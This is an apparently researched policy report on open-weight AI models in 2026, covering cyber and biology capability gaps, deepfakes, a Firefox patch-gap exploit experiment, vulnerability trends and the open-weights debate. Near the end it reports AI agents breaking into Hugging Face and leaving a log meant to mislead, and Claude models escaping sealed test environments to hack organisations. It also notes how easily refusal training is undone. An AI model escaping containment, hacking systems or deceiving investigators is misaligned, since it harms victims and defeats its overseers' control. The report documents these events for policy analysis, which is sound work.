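The ExploitBench results are the most convincing because testers with different interests got similar scores. Z.ai reported about 8.7 points out of 16, the Japanese institute measured 8.34, and CAISI got about 9.8 with its more generous method. There is no such agreement on long attacks, where the evidence comes from a few scenarios or ranges that outsiders mostly can't rerun.

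By December, AISI had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger security measures and found it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a result no open-weight model had achieved before. Neither model completed the hardest range, and by then Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

### What is known about biology

Nobody has measured the gap in biology as carefully as in cyber security. AISI's July study and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss did cover biology, and even the version retrained for biology underperformed the closed model o3. But those tests date from August 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then.

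CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions in July 2026. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. However, CAISI recorded only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about the model's safeguards but provide little evidence about its ability.

On general science, GLM-5.2 was close to the leading models. It scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 83.0% for Mythos Preview. A high score may correlate with useful knowledge of dangerous biology, but it doesn't show that a model could help someone get a laboratory procedure to work.

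The non-profit SaferAI tested more relevant tasks and found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's questions on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The biology result is the best recent sign that the gap in that field is also a matter of months, but it comes from one organisation, and newer models have since overtaken GLM-5.2. Showing how much such scores matter would require a study comparing people who do laboratory work with the model's help and people who do it without.

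### How long defenders have

AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. When a closed model gains a new ability to attack software, defenders with access to it can look for flaws before an open-weight model gives everyone the same ability. Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic admitted to its restricted programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

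Criminals may need longer to start using a new model than the gap suggests, because GLM-5.3 is as large as GLM-5.2 and needs similar hardware. But they can rent that hardware or wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year.

Finding a flaw helps only if users install the fix in time, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish changes to the code before the corrected browser reaches users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. For a flaw like that, defenders have only the days or weeks between when the fix is published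 and when users install it, no matter how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

Security agencies have advised organisations to prepare for attackers with these tools. In June 2026, the agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users. The Japanese institute suggests using test results to decide which flaws to fix first. If an open-weight model has produced a working attack on a known flaw, a company that runs the affected software could check whether its systems are exposed and fix that flaw sooner. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, and it warns against postponing a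 repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw in a test.

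## What harm and what benefit have open weights brought so far?

The clearest harm so far is sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images of real people, which open-weight image models have made easy to produce. The evidence on cyber attacks is much weaker. Researchers have shown that GLM-5.3 can build a web page that steals files from people using the current version of Firefox, but investigators have traced very few real attacks to any open-weight model. Few people have carefully measured the benefits. The best-documented one is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion, after closed services refused to process the evidence.

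### How to tell what a release adds

A fraudster who writes scam emails with an open-weight model might otherwise have written them by hand or used a closed model. Counting every misuse of open-weight models would therefore overstate the harm that publication causes. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment into six steps. For scam emails tailored to one victim, they work like this:

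1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor describes who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster works differently from a government's hackers.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Fraudsters sent such emails long before open-weight models existed, so the assessor needs to know how often they succeeded.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** These include spam filters, warnings from the operating system and laws against fraud.
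4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** If filters catch machine-written emails as often as human ones, the model may add little. If it lets one person write a thousand convincing emails a day, it may add a lot.
5. **Judge how easily defenders can respond.** They might train better filters, perhaps with the same open-weight model.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** For example, the result may depend on how fast models improve or how cheap they become to run.

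Kapoor and colleagues allow an assessor to compare releasing a model's weights with offering the same model as a closed service, not only with a world without AI. An assessor who makes this comparison has to check how well the closed service's safeguards work instead of assuming that they work.

They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects including disinformation, biological weapons and voice-cloning scams, and found six of them incomplete. The incomplete studies often lacked a baseline. For instance, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of it is also on the public internet. These studies may still have reached the right conclusions, but they did not contain enough evidence to establish them.

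Risk can build up over many releases even if each one adds only a little, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss. This is a serious problem if every developer compares its model with the best one already available. It is less of a problem for the framework as Kapoor and colleagues wrote it, because steps two and three cover the risks and defences that would exist without any open-weight models. An assessment of the tenth release from that baseline includes whatever the first nine added.

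However, the tenth developer can't use the fixed starting point to work out what its own decision would change, because the other nine models will stay in circulation regardless. A developer deciding about one model needs the comparison with the latest alternatives, while a government deciding about open weights in general needs the one with the fixed starting point. The increases also can't simply be added together, because defences improve between releases.

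Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing risks against benefits and can't cover misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

### Sexual deepfakes

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open-weight models had considerably increased the risk from fake sexual images. Such images were already common. People had made them with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had used an older technique to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight image generators added the ability to fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Once somebody publishes such a model, people with no editing skill can make new pictures of the victim. Many of these generators run on a laptop or even a phone.

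In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the University of Oxford analysed the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub that specialises in image generation. They found almost 35,000 models made to depict an identifiable person. About 96% of these depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models were LoRA add-ons, which a person can train in 15 minutes on a well-equipped home computer with as few as 20 photographs.

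Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. The count is a poor measure of how many images people made, because someone can use a downloaded model to make thousands of pictures or none. Some people also make harmless pictures of celebrities, although many of the models' descriptions indicated a sexual purpose. The count also leaves out models that people trade privately or train for their own use, which are probably the most likely to depict a classmate or former partner.

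These models broke the hubs' rules, but for a long time the hubs did little to enforce those rules. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using and sharing them.

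Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop general image generators from spreading. They thought model hubs could still act against models made to produce sexual images, and social networks could remove the images themselves. One non-profit scheme, Stop NCII, already coordinates removals across several networks. Neither measure reaches encrypted chats or small anonymous sites, where laws against making or sharing the images are also hard to enforce.

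Closed models have since caused similar harm. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised versions of photographs that women had posted on the social network X. Open weights therefore account for a smaller share of the problem. But xAI was able to restrict the feature for every user at once, which the developer of a downloaded image model cannot do.

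### Cyber attacks and the disclosures of October 2026

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about cyber attacks, judging that the use of models to find security flaws automatically added little risk. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools on their own software first, and companies paid people who reported flaws. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open-weight model to find flaws automatically.

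They also said their conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 weakened both assumptions, because anyone could download it and it nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious people could do, though their evidence came from tests, not real attacks.

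Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, looked for real attacks and found few. In early October Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little visible effect. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. A leak would have led to more incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden change. Lambert treated the warnings of catastrophe as testable predictions and thought the evidence was going against them.

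Later that month came a wave of serious disclosures, which some people called "Black October". Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists eight sets of bugs from about one week. These were among the most serious:

- PHP2Shell was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. They could let an attacker run code on a server. News of them leaked early, and the developers had to schedule emergency fixes, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026).
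- A flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store their code, received the highest possible severity score. It affected versions going back 12 years, and an attacker could exploit it without logging in, as The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) explains.

Alpine Linux, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, found that somebody had tried to use the GitLab flaw against its server. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that Alpine had upgraded GitLab, but the flaw was in Ruby, the language GitLab is written in, which needed a separate upgrade. Alpine rebuilt the server.

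The wave was part of a longer rise in published security flaws. On 13 November, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published since January, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

A disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it so that the developer could fix it, so counting these disclosures as harm from open-weight models would be a mistake. The figures also don't show which models the researchers used. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, notes that VulnCheck credits Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview with only 442 of the year's flaws, less than half a percent. The rest came from many researchers and companies, some of whom may have used open-weight models and some closed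 ones.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the earlier argument but admits to being "nervous about it". The main change is that Lambert now thinks "fine" undersells an expensive and difficult period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works. Lambert also gives more credit to people who predicted such instability without predicting disaster. By then, the trouble had mostly affected people who run large digital services, and public infrastructure had kept working.

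Lambert's narrower claim holds up, since no power grid or hospital system is known to have collapsed because of GLM-5.3. But a month or two is a short test, because intruders can stay hidden for months and criminals need time to adopt new tools. The warnings Lambert criticises are also hard to test. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wrote that the effects of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Neither gave a date or an amount of damage to check against.

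### How many flaws attackers actually use

Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck found attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that stayed stable as the number of flaws doubled. In July, VulnCheck had found that attackers exploited about 1% of flaws discovered with AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack.

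A stable share offers limited reassurance, because the number of exploited flaws still doubles when the total doubles. One public count lists 48,150 flaws for 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 up to 14 November. If the share was 1.4% in both years, attackers exploited roughly 670 of the 2025 flaws and 1,370 of the 2026 flaws.

Cisco Talos, the security research unit of the network company Cisco, got a different result from a list kept by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. Hinton (2026) gives Talos's figures, along with those for Microsoft's monthly releases, in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

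| Measure | Published flaws | Flaws known to be exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 2026 to mid-November | More than doubled | Stable share of about 1.4%, so also about doubled |
| Cisco Talos, change over one year | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Microsoft's September 2026 release | 975 | 3 |
| Microsoft's October 2026 release | 1,415 | 1 |

In the Talos figures, the exploited share fell by about a third (1.37 / 2.05 = 0.67). Microsoft's figures are much lower than the others because they count only flaws that attackers exploited before the fix came out.

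Any such ratio is unreliable, and Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not calculate one. The number of published flaws has risen partly because the body that numbers them has allowed more organisations to issue numbers. Recently published flaws have also had less time to attract attackers than older ones.

The lists of exploited flaws are incomplete as well. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoy copies of it that VulnCheck placed online in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official numbers on 8 November. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses, on eight flaws, none of which was on the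 CISA list. A count based on that list would have excluded the whole campaign, which may partly explain why VulnCheck sees more exploitation than Talos does.

Exploitation has therefore probably increased by between a third and 100%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But counts of flaws are a poor guide to damage, because one flaw in PHP can expose more computers than a hundred in obscure programs. They also can't show how much of the increase is due to open-weight models.

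### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Controlled experiments can at least show what an open-weight model makes possible. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. In that experiment, GLM-5.3 exploited the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and the corrected program reaching users.

The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against every version released between 17 September and 26 October, in one case after 12 hours. A victim only had to open a web page, which then read a file from their computer and sent it to the attacker.

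A single published fix was not always enough to produce a working attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found a way to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to files. The model then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and combined several stages into a working attack. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

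The cost of about $1,000 per attack covers computing but not preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, much of it on building a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably spend more than $1,000 on a first attack. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

Judged by the six steps, the experiment is good evidence of added risk. Attackers could already exploit the patch gap, but they needed rare expertise or access to a leading closed model. Epoch AI ran GLM-5.3 through commercial hosts, including Z.ai's own service, and none blocked the work. If a host had blocked it, an attacker could have run the weights privately.

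The experiment is weaker evidence about how much harm will follow. Lambert points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Defenders can also shorten the gap. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

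### Why so few attacks can be traced to a model

One real attack has a clear link to an open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware that arrived in emails posing as messages from officials. It used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the infected computer. CERT-UA linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained its name and sent requests to a service run by Hugging Face.

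Researchers at New York University built PromptLock, a prototype program that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. When the security company ESET found it in August 2025, it appeared to be a second case of harm, but nobody had used it in an attack.

In most other incidents, investigators don't know whether the attackers used a model, or which one. This is true of the attempt on Alpine Linux and the attacks on the OpenEMR decoys. In late October thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November 2026. The FBI's attribution doesn't identify the software the thieves used.

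After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the company could not at first tell whether the AI agents involved ran on a closed model with disabled safeguards or on an open-weight one. The agents were OpenAI's, so anyone who blamed open weights in the first week would have been wrong.

That case had an answer because a company had records of what its models had done. The evidence available to an investigator depends on where the model ran:

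- If it ran on its developer's service, the developer may have the requests, the account and the payment details.
- If it was an open-weight model on a commercial host, the host may have similar records, though the developer has none.
- If the attacker ran a private copy, the records are on the attacker's own machines. The victim sees only the commands and files that the model produced.

Those commands rarely identify the model. Parikh's test for hosted services needed answers to 40 chosen questions, and an investigator can't question a model that a criminal controls. The criminal may also have fine-tuned the model or edited its output.

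Developers of closed models can look for abuse and report it, so the public record of misuse is biased towards those models. The small number of attacks traced to open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and no evidence that they are common. A fast or well-written attack does not show that a model was involved.

### Investigating an intrusion with GLM-5.2

The benefits of open weights, like the risks, depend on what people would have done without them. Hugging Face's response to the intrusion is one of the few cases where this is fairly clear.

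The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them designed to mislead. Hugging Face first tried to analyze it with leading closed language models. An analyst has to give the model real attack commands and malicious code, but the services' safeguards blocked those requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The Stack, a technology news site, instead attributes the problem to government restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. Both may have played a part, but Hugging Face's account describes blocked requests.

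The company then used GLM-5.2, running on its own servers, to help reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the working credentials in the log left the company's systems.

This is a single case, and Hugging Face's business is distributing open-weight models, so it has reason to present them favourably. But the problem it describes is general, because safeguards that block hacking requests also block some of the people who respond to attacks. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It does not conclude that closed services should drop their safeguards. Closed developers could reduce the advantage of open models by approving security teams in advance, although an approved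 team would still have to send the evidence to an outside company.

Open-weight models can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models when two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested it on investigations and on finding vulnerabilities. Lawfare reports that researchers are getting better at finding bugs with these models. Nobody has yet shown how many of the flaws fixed in 2026 would have gone unnoticed without open-weight models.

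### Cost, privacy and research

Lower cost is the easiest benefit to measure. Axios puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar saving when it compared GLM-5.2 with the older Opus 4.6 on a simulated network. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a larger saving, with similar programming ability for as little as a quarter of the price. The estimates vary because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. They compare prices on commercial services, and a company that buys its own GPUs saves money only if it keeps them busy.

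People who start from published weights, such as a university or small company adapting a model to its own language or subject, also avoid the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that cost for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, as about $6 million (3.3 million GPU hours at $1.80 an hour). The saving is smaller where a closed service offers fine-tuning at a reasonable price.

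Privacy benefits are harder to measure, because success means that nothing leaked. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to matter most in fields such as health care and finance, where the law or professional duty may prevent an organisation from sending records to an outside company. Without open weights, such an organisation might not be able to use a model at all. Running the model in-house removes the need to trust an outside service, but the organisation still has to protect its own servers, and a malicious model file could expose the records it wanted to keep private.

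Open weights let outsiders do some kinds of research that they otherwise could not, and this has given the public new information about the safety of models. Microsoft's scanner for hidden backdoors has to read a model's internal calculations. Hossain and colleagues could attack the safeguards of 21 models because they had the weights. The audits that caught hosts serving the wrong Llama model needed a trusted copy for comparison.

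Published weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly withdraw old closed models. Some studies need a model without the filters that closed services add. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated how people behave online, including their abusive messages, which most closed models would have suppressed. But researchers also need the training data to check whether it contained the answers to a test.

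## Should the most capable models be published?

Most models should be published, and hardly anyone in the 2026 dispute disagrees. The dispute is over the few that could help someone carry out a serious cyber or biological attack. The case for testing those models first is strong, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. The case for withholding them permanently is weaker, because a rival may publish an equally capable model within months.

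### From GPT-2 to Meta's first closed model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had published a replica.

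Meta tried a different restriction in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had put the files online for anyone to download. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, openly that July.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists both among the key open-weight releases, along with R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on problems that need step-by-step reasoning. Many other Chinese models followed. Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) treats gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weight language model in more than five years, as part of the American response.

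In April 2026 Meta, the company that had done the most to popularise open weights in America, released its first closed model. By that summer most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the debate in Washington about publishing weights was also about China.

### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 intensified the dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with his first post on X, sharing an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" (Fortune, 2026).

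The signatories asked the government to avoid premature restrictions, give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and tests. They did not ask any company to publish its best model. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace.

Amazon signed the open letter about a week late, and accounts differ on whether it signed at all because the list of signatories kept growing. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version, without Amazon, Google or OpenAI. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* counted 77 signatories on 28 July and noted that Amazon was still missing. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 on 2 August, including Amazon.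 Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270, also including Amazon. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline.

### Power and dependence

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If only a few companies have the most capable models, they can set the price, decide which uses to allow and drop a customer they dislike. A government with authority over those companies can do the same. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, makes the stronger claim that open weights are the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian governments.

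Organizations that depend on a supplier's model can lose access to it. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. A German hospital or an Indian software company that had built a product on one of them could do nothing about it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only a day later. No government can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 already running on a company's own servers.

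But publishing a model spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to make one. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 no longer needs Z.ai to use that version, but still needs Z.ai or a competitor to make the next one. Meta's decision in April shows that a developer can stop publishing its weights. Running the largest models also takes expensive GPUs, which come mainly from Nvidia and are subject to American export controls. An authoritarian government can download the same files as the activists who oppose it, and can run far more copies. Open weights therefore limit what AI companies can do to their customers, but do much less to limit chip makers or governments with large data centres.

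Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also worries most about concentrated power, but in the hands of an authoritarian government. In a reply to the letter that Anthropic published on 27 July, he said his main fear was that such a government would build models more powerful than America's and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter whether those models have open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army. This is a fair point about China, but it doesn't address the concern that a handful of American companies, including Anthropic, could also hold too much power.

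### Outside scrutiny

The letter's signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which many people consider more secure because anyone can look for flaws in it. Outsiders have learned a lot from published weights, including how to search for backdoors and how easily a model's refusal training can be undone.

Flaws in published weights are harder to repair than flaws in open-source software. If someone finds a flaw in Linux, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and most users will install the new version. Nobody can reliably find the faulty numbers in a set of weights. A developer can train a safer version, but a person who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old file.

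The signatories make a stronger argument when they say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic then had to report something similar. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that several Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, as early as April. One model uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Outsiders depended on Anthropic to find and disclose these incidents.

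This is good evidence that closed models aren't necessarily safe, but it hardly supports publication. The models escaped during internal testing, and a company that publishes all its weights also has to test them privately first, so it could have the same accident. The developer of a closed model can still stop it unless a thief or an insider has copied the weights.

### When others publish anyway

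Suppose five developers can each build a model with a dangerous ability, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. With ten developers, it falls to 11%. One company's restraint therefore protects people for less time as more companies catch up. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, for example, gave about four months of protection.

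Huang concludes that America should have strong open models of its own. "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models," he wrote, in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). If only Chinese developers published strong models, customers who wanted to run their own model would use a Chinese one. Nearly 200 startups made a related argument to the administration two days before the letter. ComplexDiscovery reports that they warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few large American suppliers.

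The calculation above also has a weakness, because developers do not decide independently. One release can encourage another, as when OpenAI published gpt-oss after DeepSeek and others had published their models. A release can also be meant to discourage rivals. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his board that publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3 would help discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came out in a lawsuit.

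Even when a rival is certain to publish, withholding a model delays publication until the rival acts, and that delay is useful if people spend it fixing software. The probabilities also support an agreement among all five developers as strongly as they support giving up.

### What restraint is supposed to buy

Amodei's reply to the letter is more moderate than some of his critics expected. He wrote that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the threat he fears. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

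Amodei objects to publishing models that could help with cyber or biological attacks, because nobody can withdraw or monitor them once the weights are public. The signatories accept most of this, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

He gives the example of a pandemic. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. In software, a programmer may fix a flaw in hours and send the correction to millions of computers. Wide access could therefore help defenders in cyber security but attackers in biology. The signatories mostly discuss cyber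 security.

Nobody can say how much open weights have contributed to the repairs or the attacks of 2026, and there is no good public evidence that any open-weight model can do what Amodei describes in biology. He wants rigorous testing before release to answer such questions. Testing can show what a model can do, but it can't measure how quickly hospitals install updates or factories make vaccines, which also affects whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

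In place of a ban, Amodei supports three measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones.

He acknowledges that the tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because it would be as vulnerable to them as anyone.

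Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the argument about time most directly. In *The Defender's Window*, he warned in August 2026 that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The passage links to GLM-5.3 without naming it, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out. Brockman urged companies to have AI check their systems immediately, but did not ask anyone to stop the release. He wrote that ChatGPT found 13 problems with his own simple website in about 15 minutes, including a setting that let strangers forge email from his address, and fixed them over the next hour.

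Brockman expects that AI may eventually favour defenders, because it can write more secure code and prove mathematically that a program lacks certain flaws. If he is right, the danger is greatest while old software still contains decades of undiscovered mistakes, and delaying publication by a few months could prevent a lot of damage. But if new code introduces flaws as quickly as defenders remove old ones, the delay would only postpone the damage. It is too early to tell which is happening. Lambert, who had argued that the world would have coped with an open-weight Mythos, also expects an expensive period of repair, so he and Brockman disagree more about how bad that period will be than about where it leads.

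People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, with restrictions only for unacceptable risks that can't be reduced by less burdensome means. The Centre for the Governance of AI is more cautious. In a statement collected by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, it accepts that open-sourcing has mostly done more good than harm, but thinks some highly capable models may carry risks extreme enough to reverse that. The default matters more here than for most products, because a regulator can recall a dangerous car after the first accidents but can't recall open weights once they have caused provable harm.

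### Accusations of distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a small, cheap version of its own large model. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's closed model without permission. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale to make Kimi K3. A Moonshot executive had denied distillation the day before and credited the company's own design.

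The government has published little to support the accusation. According to ComplexDiscovery, several researchers told CNN that they doubted Moonshot had had enough time. Fable 5 became public only in June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. SiliconANGLE found no evidence that Moonshot had used Anthropic's more restricted model, Mythos. The best evidence would be Anthropic's records of accounts and requests, which outsiders cannot see, or Moonshot's training data, which it has not released.

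Distillation may explain why open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Amodei argues that it lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. If he is right, stopping it would widen the gap and give defenders more time without restricting anyone's right to publish. GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt this, because Z.ai attributes the model's improvement at hacking to practice on automatically graded tasks. Such practice does not require a competitor's answers, though Z.ai may also have used some.

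The letter's signatories want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying instead of broad limits on the technique, and Amodei wrote that he wants the same. The two sides could still disagree about how much evidence the government needs before it punishes a company.

### Who gains from each answer

Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models, so Huang has a reason to want more of these models. Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms that signed have invested in startups that would otherwise pay for closed models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, but two of the three then signed.

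This was a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because the letter did not require OpenAI and Google to publish their best models. Both companies make most of their money from closed models but also publish smaller open ones, which Brockman called "complementary" to OpenAI's other products when it released gpt-oss (Fortune, 2025). Brockman also had a commercial interest in his later warning, because he recommended OpenAI's security tools to the companies he was warning, although he noted that competitors sell similar ones.

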